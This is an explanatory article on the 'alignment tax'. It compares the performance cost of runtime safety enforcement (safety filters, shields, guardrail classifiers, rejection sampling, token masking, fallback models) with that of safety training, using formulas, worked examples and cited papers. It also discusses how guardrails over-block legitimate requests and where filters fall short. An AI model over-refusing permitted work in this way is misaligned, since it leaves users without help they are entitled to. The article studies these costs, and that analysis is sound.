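# The Alignment Tax of Runtime Safety Enforcement Compared with Safety Training

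## What is the alignment tax, and where does runtime enforcement fit in?

The alignment tax is the extra burden of making an AI system safe, compared with the same system without the safety measures. "Alignment" means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend without causing harm. The burden may be worse performance, more computing, longer waits or more work for the developer. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI safety research, notes that the tax is not only money and describes its two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If it is total, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the only options are to deploy an unaligned system or none at all.

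Developers can train a system to behave well. They can also use runtime enforcement, which leaves the system unchanged and adds a separate mechanism that checks each action or answer before it takes effect and stops or changes the bad ones. Most writing on the alignment tax is about training, and the standard way of measuring the tax can show zero for a runtime mechanism that burdens its users considerably.

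### Origin of the term

An early version of the alignment tax idea concerned development time. In a 2017 proposition, now on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. He proposed that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

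The alignment researcher Paul Christiano included the alignment tax in an overview of the field in a 2019 talk, whose slides appear in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment there, Rohin Shah glossed the term as "extra technical cost for safety". Christiano distinguished two responses, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry traces to the version of the talk published in April 2020. Companies and governments can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by coordinating so that nobody loses out by paying. Or researchers can reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align.

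Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the alignment tax on language models at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and ran the same tests with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size. The tax from this intervention was therefore small for the larger models, though Askell and colleagues added that more intensive interventions might well impose a larger one.

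### The usual formula

Later work mostly ties the tax to training. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text and then train it further to be safe, which changes the weights from $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ to $\theta_{\text{safe}}$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it:

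$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's score on a set of general tests. If a model scores 70 before safety training and 66 after it, the alignment tax is four points. A negative tax means that the model's score improved.

Some definitions also specify what causes the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice". This excludes any losses caused by runtime enforcement. "Inevitably" is also too strong, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, as Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

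Leike's own scheme is broader, separating performance taxes from development taxes (researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes, the weeks or months between having a raw model and having one fit for release. Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs to match the original model's score. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, average computing rises to 1.3 times the original, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts all four answers as extra although the model would have written one of them anyway.) This measure is useful for runtime enforcement because much of the tax there is already extra computing.

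### A delivery robot

Much of the theory of runtime enforcement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Take a robot that carries parcels across a town. Its controller is the *agent*. The *state*, $s$, is the robot's situation at one moment: its position and speed, its battery, the people nearby. An *action*, $a$, is something it can do next, such as braking or turning left. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and is usually a trained network. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, $r$, a number that the designers use to express how well the task is going. The *return* is the sum of all these rewards, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. Because traffic and pedestrians are unpredictable, what matters is a policy's average return:

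$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Suppose the robot loses one point for each minute on the road and gains 20 when the parcel arrives, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A short route through a school yard takes three minutes before the reward for arrival, so its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 14.58 = 11.87. A detour around the yard takes five minutes and returns 7.71. If safety requires the detour, it lowers the return on every delivery by 4.16 points.

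### Safety through training

The simplest way to train the robot to be careful is to subtract points for collisions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways this can go wrong. The designers may overlook something when they write the reward, the trained policy may fail in situations unlike those in training, or the agent may learn to be safe and ignore the task.

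Constrained training keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a separate account. Each collision adds to a safety cost, $J_c(\pi)$ is the average total of that cost, and the designers set a budget $B$:

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B$$

The budget applies to an average. Suppose the school yard carries a 2% risk of a collision, the detour carries none, and the budget is one collision per hundred deliveries. Ignoring any delay that a collision causes, the best policy within the budget takes the yard half the time, which returns 9.79 on average and uses the whole budget. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to the constrained problem because a policy can satisfy it and still suffer rare catastrophes. The paper instead requires that the system never enter a failure state, with probability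 one. Constrained training also gives no protection while it is under way, because the agent learns what is unsafe partly by doing it.

Safety training for language models usually means fine-tuning on examples of good answers and refusals, or rewarding the answers that people prefer. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) represents this as a change in the model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, while the question $x$ stays the same. Because the model uses the new weights for every answer, any ability lost in training also affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with safety.

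### Safety at runtime

Runtime enforcement leaves the model's weights unchanged and acts on what the model proposes. In the notation of Oh and colleagues, the policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$, and a *safety filter* $\phi$ turns it into the action $\phi(s,a)$ that the robot carries out. A good filter looks ahead, because a robot heading for a wall at full speed can no longer avoid hitting it once it is closer than its braking distance. The ideal filter in their paper therefore changes an action only if that action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.

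Four terms describe what a runtime mechanism does, and they apply to robots and chatbots alike.

| Term | Meaning | Delivery robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Checking each proposal before it takes effect | Comparing each speed command with the distance the robot needs to stop | A classifier reads the user's request, the draft answer or both |
| Rejection | Refusing to let a proposal through | The robot may not pull out into the road | A request for a nerve-agent recipe never reaches the model |
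| Override | Changing a proposal or putting another in its place | The policy asks for 2 metres per second near a child and the wheels get 0.5 | The system removes a stranger's home address from the draft |
| Fallback | What the system uses instead of the blocked proposal | A simple controller that brings the robot to a halt | A standard refusal, or an answer from a weaker model |

For robots, Krasowski and colleagues sort the options by how they alter the action. Action replacement replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, either picked at random or supplied by a failsafe controller. Action projection looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent chose, so a command to drive too fast becomes a command to drive as fast as is safe. Action masking lets the agent choose only from actions that have already passed the check.

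Runtime enforcement for language models usually uses a *guardrail classifier*, a separate model or small probe that judges inputs or outputs. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes guardrails as a protective layer around the model that doesn't require fine-tuning the model itself, with examples including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool. The framework in *Safety Context Injection* assesses each query, refuses the clearly dangerous ones, and passes the rest to the model with added safety context.

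A comparison between training and enforcement can easily mislead unless it holds the level of safety fixed, or at least states it. In the robot example, a filter that bars the school yard outright lowers the return to 7.71, while constrained training achieved 9.79. But the filter also prevents the one collision per hundred deliveries that the trained policy is allowed.

### Why the usual formula misses runtime costs

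When the safety mechanism sits outside the model, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are identical. Sun and colleagues' formula then gives a tax of exactly zero, no matter how many harmless requests the mechanism blocks. They say that external guards add delay and complexity, but their formula doesn't include either.

Part of the remedy is to test the whole system with the mechanism on and then off. Askell and colleagues did something similar when they tested models with and without their prompt, which changed no weights. A prompt falls short of enforcement because it can only steer a model, not block anything. The large models scored better on programming with the prompt, but the scores did not reflect the room it took up in the limited text that a model can read at once, or the computing and memory it wasted each time. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues trained the models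 to behave as if the prompt were there, which moved the intervention from runtime into the weights. Human testers preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, a slight sign that the move made the models' responses worse.

Comparing standard benchmark scores with a guardrail on and off can also understate the tax. A set of school mathematics problems contains hardly anything for a guardrail to block, so the two scores will be close even if the guardrail often blocks nurses' questions about overdoses. Leike gives the commercial example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety measures. These made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, which Leike counts as a performance tax. Competitors with fewer restrictions were adopted more widely, although Leike concedes that the products differed in other ways too.

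### What to count

The first effect of runtime enforcement to account for is lost task performance, which can occur even when an intervention is correct. A robot sent on a detour arrives later, and a user whose request goes to a weaker model gets a weaker answer.

False blocks, where enforcement stops something acceptable, are a separate loss. Even mechanisms with a mathematical guarantee produce them. The safety checks that Krasowski and colleagues describe never approve an unsafe action, as long as the model of the robot and its surroundings covers everything relevant to safety. They achieve this by overestimating the range of outcomes an action might lead to, so they can also reject safe actions. Guardrail classifiers have no such guarantee, and they both block acceptable content and let unacceptable content through.

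The computing and delay added by runtime enforcement vary widely between designs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) compares separate guardrail models, which must reread the whole answer, with a probe that reuses the main model's computation. For an answer of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the separate guardrail adds nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes of memory. The probe adds about 25 milliseconds and two or three megabytes, whatever the answer's length. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that inspects every tool call of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Each check takes about 600 milliseconds and a task involves 4.22 checks on average, so the guardrail adds 2.53 seconds per task. This is only 7.24% of the total time because the agent itself is slow. The same check would take up a much larger share of the response time for a chatbot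 that replies in a second.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes one of the slower methods, which intervenes in the model's word-by-word predictions instead of judging finished text. Its default setting made three models 4.9 to 6.5 times slower, and one model's average response time rose from 3.3 seconds to 16.9. A faster setting kept about 80% of the safety benefit and took roughly twice the original time.

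*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of implementing a safety technique as part of its alignment tax, along with any loss of ability, because developers are more likely to adopt techniques that fit into their existing process. For training, Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. Runtime mechanisms also take work to build. A guardrail classifier needs examples of harmful and harmless requests, and a robot's filter needs a sound model of how the robot moves. Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe methods cannot be used without such a model.

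## How is the cost of a runtime intervention calculated?

Lost task performance has two components, and a better runtime mechanism can reduce only one of them. The *constraint cost* is the gap between the best possible policy and the best safe policy. Every method of enforcement must pay it, because it comes from the safety requirement itself. The *enforcement cost* is the gap between the best safe policy and what a given method achieves. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $\pi^*_{\text{safe}}$ the best safe one, and $\pi_\phi$ the policy that results when a filter $\phi$ corrects the actions of a policy $\pi$. Then

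$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\phi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{constraint cost}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*_{\text{safe}}) - J(\pi_\phi)}_{\text{enforcement cost}}$$

In the delivery example, keeping the robot out of the school yard has a constraint cost of 4.16. Suppose the filter also overestimates how far pedestrians might step into the road and therefore closes a safe street. The robot now needs six minutes, and its return falls from 7.71 to 5.94. This loss of 1.77 is enforcement cost. A more accurate filter would recover it, but no filter that keeps the robot out of the yard can recover the 4.16.

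### Choosing a baseline

This robot's tax is 5.93 when measured against an unrestricted robot and 1.77 when measured against the best safe robot, with the same filter and the same streets in both cases. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a reported tax.

Oh and colleagues use the best safe policy as their reference point. They prove that a perfect filter, which changes only the actions that would leave the safe set, has no enforcement cost once training has converged. The theorem doesn't address the constraint cost, and their experiments, in which a simulated car drives to a goal or around a circle, don't measure it. One baseline uses constrained training with a budget for violations. The other uses a standard learning algorithm, but each episode ends as soon as the car breaks a safety rule, so a violation forfeits all later reward. Oh and colleagues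 at one point call these baselines "unconstrained", although both have an incentive to be safe.

The enforcement cost can also be negative, but only if the method's safety standard is looser than its baseline's. The robot with constrained training had a return of 9.79 and an enforcement cost of −2.08.

Outside small simulations, nobody knows the best safe policy or the best unrestricted one, so the practical baseline is the same trained policy with the filter off. This comparison measures the filter's effect on that policy, and the result depends on how the policy already behaves. If the robot has already learned to take the detour, turning the filter on changes nothing and the measured cost is zero, even though the robot earns 4.16 less than it would by going through the yard.

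### The cost of an override

For this last baseline, there is an exact formula that uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards when the unfiltered policy $\pi$ chooses every action. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\pi$ chooses every later action. The *advantage* of the action, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse it is than what $\pi$ does on average in that state.

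Kakade and Langford published the performance difference lemma in 2002, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on a training method for robots and games, restates it with a proof. Applied to a filter, it gives the difference in return as the sum of the advantages of the actions that the filtered system carries out:

$$J(\pi_\phi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

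The proof uses the fact that the advantage at step $t$ equals, on average, the reward $r_t$ plus the discounted value of the next state, $\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, minus the value of the current state, $V^\pi(s_t)$. When we discount these terms and sum them over a whole run, the value of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the total discounted reward of the filtered run minus the value of the starting state, and the average value of the starting state is the return of the unfiltered policy.

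Most steps contribute nothing to the sum. The actions that $\pi$ proposes have an average advantage of zero in every state, because the advantage compares them with their own average. The only contribution therefore comes from steps where the filter replaces the proposal. For each of these, define the drop in long-run value as $D = Q^\pi(s, a) - Q^\pi(s, \phi(s,a))$, the value of the proposed action minus the value of the replacement. The lost return is then

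$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\phi) = \frac{\rho \, \bar{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\rho$ is the discounted share of steps that the filter overrides and $\bar{D}$ is the mean drop per override, with the same discounting. The divisor appears because the weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes the lemma in this normalised form. "Discounted" means that early steps count for more. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first hundred steps carry about 63% of the total weight.

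At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies by 100. If one filter overrides 2% of steps and each override lowers long-run value by 0.5, its cost is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.0. If a second filter overrides only 0.5% of steps but each override lowers long-run value by 5, its cost is 0.005 × 5 × 100 = 2.5. The second filter intervenes a quarter as often but has two and a half times the cost, so the intervention rate alone is not enough to rank filters by cost.

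We can check the formula with the delivery robot. Suppose its policy always proposes the school yard. The filter overrides the first step and puts the robot on the detour, and the policy then follows the road. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has a weight of 0.1, so $\rho = 0.1$. The drop is 11.87 − 7.71 = 4.16. The lost return is 0.1 × 4.16 / 0.1 = 4.16, which equals the drop, as it should.

The drop can be negative. If the policy is about to drive into a wall and a crash would end the delivery, the replacement action has a higher long-run value, so the override raises the return. A filter can therefore improve the performance of a policy that is prone to crashing.

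The formula uses the states that the filtered system visits, but its values assume that the filter is off from the next step on. An operator might instead run the filter silently and log what it would have blocked. The lemma also works for these logs, but then the states come from unfiltered runs and the drop must be in the value of continuing with the filter on. Combining unfiltered states with unfiltered values gives only an approximation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* shows that this approximation accounts for the first disagreement between two policies but misses the later ones, and that its error is at most proportional to the square of the highest disagreement rate in any state. This bound is small when two policies differ slightly everywhere, but not when a filter overrides nearly every proposal at a school gate and none on an empty road, because the highest rate is then close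 to one.

### A bound that uses only the immediate reward

Long-run values are hard to estimate, so a bound that needs only the immediate reward would be convenient. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) offers one for a driving shield called CPSS. The shield starts with a safety budget for the whole trip and limits each action's safety cost to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car has used 6 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 4/50, or 0.08. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. When a proposed action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk of bringing the car too close to something.

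Let $\eta$ be the highest probability of an intervention at any step, and $\Delta_r$ the most that an intervention can change the reward of that one step. Tomashevskiy's theorem then limits the change in value:

$$\left|V^{\text{shield}}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\eta\,\Delta_r}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound looks almost the same as the exact formula, but it uses the immediate change in reward instead of the drop in long-run value. The substitution depends on a *coupling*, a way of pairing a shielded run with an unshielded one. At each step, the proof in the paper's appendix compares the rewards for the executed and proposed actions in the same state $s_t$. The two rewards are equal unless the shield acts, in which case they differ by at most $\Delta_r$. The average difference per step is at most $\eta\Delta_r$, and summing these with discounting gives the bound.

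The shielded and unshielded cars do not stay in the same state. Once the shield makes one car brake, that car is further back, in different traffic, and later rewards can differ even at steps where the shield does nothing. The proof limits only the gap between the rewards the shielded car collects and the rewards its policy's proposed actions would have earned in the states it visited, not in the states an unshielded car would have visited.

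The error can be large, as in the delivery robot example. The robot loses one point for the first minute on the road whether it enters the yard or starts the detour. The override therefore doesn't change the immediate reward, so $\Delta_r = 0$ and the bound on the loss is zero, but the actual loss is 4.16.

The bound does hold when an intervention leaves later states unchanged, as with a chatbot that answers unrelated questions from different users. For a car or robot, where an intervention changes later states, $\Delta_r$ must instead be the largest drop in long-run value. If one-step rewards lie within a range of width $R$, that drop can be as large as $R/(1-\gamma)$, and the guaranteed limit becomes $\eta R/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is a hundred times as large as $\eta R/(1-\gamma)$.

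*Trust Region Policy Optimization* couples two policies by giving them the same random numbers, and treats their states as matching only until the policies first disagree. If a filter had an independent 2% chance of intervening at each step, 87% of runs would have diverged within a hundred steps.

The cost of an override depends on whether the system can recover from it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the equivalent cost for systems that learn by copying an expert. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and each departure adds at most $u$ to the cost of the rest of the task, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. In the worst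 case, $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the extra cost grows with $T^2$. For a filter, the unfiltered policy takes the expert's place and an override counts as a departure. Then $u$ is small if the filter makes a robot pause for a second, and large if it sends the robot onto a one-way road.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the worst case based on when the first mistake happens, assuming that every later step is also bad. With 100 steps, a 2% chance of a mistake at each, and a loss of one point per bad step, the expected loss is 2 points if each mistake affects only its own step, but about 57 if the system never recovers from its first mistake.

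### What the driving experiment measured

Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four driving simulations: merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Each ran under four traffic conditions, from stable to highly changeable. The same trained policy drove with and without the shield, so any difference comes from the shield. Averaged across all simulations and conditions, the shield reduced the collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, or by 91.6%. The racetrack had the largest reduction, from 0.0863 to 0.0032, and the intersection the smallest, from 0.0450 to 0.0073.

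The gain was smaller than these averages in merging under the most changeable traffic, where the collision rate fell from 0.0254 to 0.0198, about 22%. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments used few random seeds and short training. Several of the reported standard deviations are larger than the collision rates.

The experiment doesn't fully measure the alignment tax. Its other two measures, how often the car came too close to something and its minimum distance from other vehicles or boundaries, also concern safety. Tomashevskiy reports neither the task return nor the intervention rate, so readers cannot calculate the bound or check it. A shield that made the car drive very slowly might also have cut collisions by 90%. The results don't show whether CPSS did this, because they omit the cars' speeds and the number of trips completed.

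### Costs without any overrides

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) calculates the cost against a different baseline. Its method, SAILR, monitors an agent during training. When the agent proposes an action that is more than a set margin riskier than a safe backup policy's action, the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm then treats the episode as finished, with a penalty of −1. After training, the agent runs without the intervention mechanism.

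With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error from imperfect training, and $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability, averaged over run lengths with discounting, that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention at some point. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $P(\pi^*) = 1\%$, the bound is 2 points out of a possible 100, plus the training error.

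The relevant intervention rate here is that of the policy the agent might otherwise have learned. Wagener and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent in their scheme never triggers an intervention, but it may still have lost return because the mechanism kept it away from rewarding places during training. For example, the filter never acts on the delivery robot that learned to take the detour, but the robot still incurs the whole constraint cost on every trip.

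The comparison policy also determines which costs the bound covers. If the mechanism is compared with the best safe policy, the bound limits the enforcement cost, and only the training error remains if the mechanism would never override that policy. If the comparison is with the best unrestricted policy, the bound also covers the constraint cost.

### Rejecting whole answers

A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of return. One alternative is to measure how far enforcement moves the model's answers away from what it would have written. A language model gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt some probability $a(y)$. Suppose a checker rejects unsafe answers, the model fails the check with probability $p$, and the system keeps drawing new answers until one passes. The answers that come out have the distribution

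$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)}{1-p} \text{ for safe answers, and } 0 \text{ for unsafe ones}$$

Resampling makes all safe answers more likely by the same factor, so their relative odds do not change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two sentences that both pass the check, one saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America and the other that they were first cultivated in Africa. If the model is a hundred times more likely to generate the South American version, that ratio stays the same after rejection. On this measure, resampling does not distort the model's knowledge among the answers that pass.

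Kim and colleagues also prove that no other distribution over safe answers is closer to the original. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL. It is the average logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, and it is zero only when two distributions are identical. For any distribution $q$ that produces only safe answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g) + \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a)$$

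A divergence is never negative, so the left side is smallest when $q$ equals $g$. Every safe answer is $1/(1-p)$ times as likely under $g$ as under $a$, so the last term is $-\log(1-p)$. The identity has the same structure as the split between constraint cost and enforcement cost. The term $-\log(1-p)$ is the shift any method must make to exclude the unsafe answers, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)$ is the additional shift a particular method causes.

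Resampling adds no further shift, but it takes computing time. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the expected number of draws for single tokens, and the same calculation holds for whole answers. If the checker rejects an answer with probability $p$, the system needs $1/(1-p)$ draws on average. When the checker rejects 10% of answers, the divergence is 0.105 (using natural logarithms) and the system needs 1.11 draws on average, a tax of 11% in extra computing. When it rejects 90%, the divergence is 2.30 and the system needs ten draws on average, a tax of 900%.

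Estimating draws from the average rejection rate can miss most of the extra draws. Suppose nine prompts in ten never produce an unsafe answer and the tenth does so 90% of the time. The average rejection rate is 9%, which would imply 1 / 0.91 ≈ 1.10 draws per prompt. The true average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 draws, because the tenth prompt needs ten draws on average.

Divergence is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. If nine of the model's ten typical answers are helpful but trigger an oversensitive checker, and the tenth is an apology, resampling will return the apology every time. Always apologizing is useless, even though it is the closest distribution to the original that passes the checker.

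Training can reduce the number of draws. Kim and colleagues first train the model towards $g$, then apply rejection to the output of the trained model, $a'$. They prove that $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a')$ limits both the remaining distortion and the logarithm of the expected number of draws. If training reduces that divergence to 0.3, the system needs at most 1.35 draws on average. They argue that training cannot fully replace the check, because ordinary fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero, so some chance of a forbidden answer always remains. They also prove, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some models and constraints no efficient word-by-word model can reproduce $g$ exactly.

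### Blocking word by word

Another approach is to check the text as the model writes it and mask (block) any next token that would make the answer unsafe. This avoids writing whole answers that are then discarded, but it produces a different distribution of answers.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of wasps, and the model is equally likely to start its answer with "Call" or "Mix". Answers that start with "Call" recommend a pest controller and are always safe. Of the answers that start with "Mix", 10% recommend soap and water, which is safe, and 90% describe a mixture that gives off poisonous gas. Masking leaves both openings at 50% because each can lead to a safe answer. After "Mix", it blocks the poisonous recipe, so the model has to continue with soap and water. As a result, half of the final answers recommend a pest controller and half recommend soap and water.

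If whole answers are rejected instead, the probability that the model writes a "Call" answer and it is accepted is 0.5. For a "Mix" answer, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by the total of 0.55 shows that 91% of accepted answers are "Call" and 9% are "Mix". Under masking, "Mix" answers make up half of the output, although the model would have written an acceptable one only one time in twenty.

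*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula for this distortion. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their total, so an answer gains more from steps where that total is small. The soap-and-water answer passes through a step where the total is only 10%, so masking multiplies its probability by ten and cancels its original ten-to-one disadvantage. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that, to get the right distribution, the system would have to weight each candidate token by the model's probability of eventually completing a valid answer after choosing it. In the example, it would weight "Call" by 1 and "Mix" by 0.1, which gives 91/9 again.

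Masking can distort the output probabilities just because some openings have more valid endings than others. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of random three-digit strings of zeros and ones that must contain exactly one 1. The three valid strings should each have probability 1/3, but masking produces 100 half the time and 010 and 001 a quarter of the time each. This happens because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an opening 1 has only one valid ending while an opening 0 has two.

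In real text, a model can obey a constraint and still reach a point where it has no natural way to continue. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a model that may not use words of more than five letters and has already written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Their method generates several versions in parallel and drops those that reach a point where few likely tokens are permitted.

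A filter can also estimate the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) blocks any token that takes this probability below a threshold and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. In the wasp example, a threshold of 0.2 blocks "Mix" at the start, because only 10% of answers that begin with it end safely. This also blocks the harmless advice about soap and water.

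| Method | "Call" | "Mix" | Divergence from the original model | Part that depends on the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting whole answers | 91% | 9% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Masking unsafe tokens | 50% | 50% | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Look-ahead filter, threshold 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.10 |

By this measure, the look-ahead filter does less damage than masking, even though it completely removes one kind of safe answer. It also needs only one draw, while rejection needs 1.8 on average.

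Einbinder and colleagues derive an upper limit on false blocks, the share of safe answers that such a filter would disrupt. In the example, the limit is 20% and the actual share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Their theorem assumes that the filter knows the true probability of a safe ending. In practice, a trained classifier estimates this probability, so the guarantee may fail. They therefore set the threshold using a separate set of safe answers instead.

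### Rerouting to another model

When a guardrail classifier stops a request, the system still has to return something. If it passes flagged requests to a fallback, its overall score is a blend of the two models' scores. With $f$ as the share of requests that the classifier flags,

$$S = (1-f)\,M_{\text{unflagged}} + f\,F_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $M_{\text{unflagged}}$ is the main model's average score on the requests that pass, and $F_{\text{flagged}}$ is the fallback's average score on those that don't. Subtracting this from the main model's score without the classifier gives a tax of $f\,(M_{\text{flagged}} - F_{\text{flagged}})$. This is again the share of interventions multiplied by the mean drop for each one. There is no division by $1-\gamma$, because one user's rerouted question does not affect the next user's.

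Suppose the classifier flags 5% of questions, which go to a fallback. The main model scores 80 on the unflagged questions. It would have scored 70 on the flagged ones, but the fallback scores 40. The blended score is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78. Without the classifier it would have been 79.5, so the tax is 1.5 points. If the fallback were a standard refusal that scored zero, the tax would be 3.5 points.

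The combined score must use each model's score on the questions it answers. Flagged questions may well be harder than average for a weaker model, for instance if they concern advanced biology or computer security. If the fallback scores 65 on the whole test, blending the two models' overall averages would give a tax of about 0.7 points, less than half the true figure.

When a test scores a multi-step agent on whole tasks, $f$ has to be the fraction of tasks affected rather than the fraction of steps. If a classifier reroutes 2% of steps at random and each task takes fifty steps, 64% of tasks will contain at least one rerouted step. The formula then has to use 64% as $f$, together with the average score of those tasks. Multiplying the drop in score per affected task by 2% would understate the tax by a factor of about thirty.

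## Must a safety filter lower performance at all?

No filter can recover the performance lost to the safety constraint itself, but a filter can in principle enforce the constraint without any further loss. Many researchers have assumed otherwise, and the assumption is still common. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Turning Safety into Competence* that people often see filtering as sacrificing a robot's overall performance.

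### Why filters seemed to hold learning back

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studied action projection, in which a filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The closest safe action need not be the best safe action. Suppose a robot wants to pass a crate on the left at an unsafe speed. The filter makes it pass on the left very slowly, which is worth 2, even though passing safely on the right is worth 7.

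For agents that estimate the value of every action, Gros and colleagues instead recommend choosing the safe action with the highest value. For methods that adjust the policy directly, they derive corrections to the learning signal. Their warning applies to policies trained as if the filter did not exist, and they do not establish how much performance those policies lose.

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, objected to shields that engineers build before training and never update. Such a shield keeps the system inside a region where a simple backup policy is provably safe, which can rule out better behaviour that is also safe. And when the shield acts, the executed action doesn't depend on the agent's network, so the agent learns nothing useful from that step. Their method updates the shield during training.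 It outperformed a fixed shield on four of ten control tasks, two of them by a wide margin, but on eight of the tasks, building new shields took an average of 87% of training time.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes a third complaint, *chattering*, which several types of filter cause. A controller steers towards the edge of the safe region and the filter pushes it back. Because the controller doesn't account for the filter, it steers towards the edge again, and the system oscillates instead of getting on with its task. Chattering can even weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter's model of the robot may be inaccurate when commands change so abruptly.

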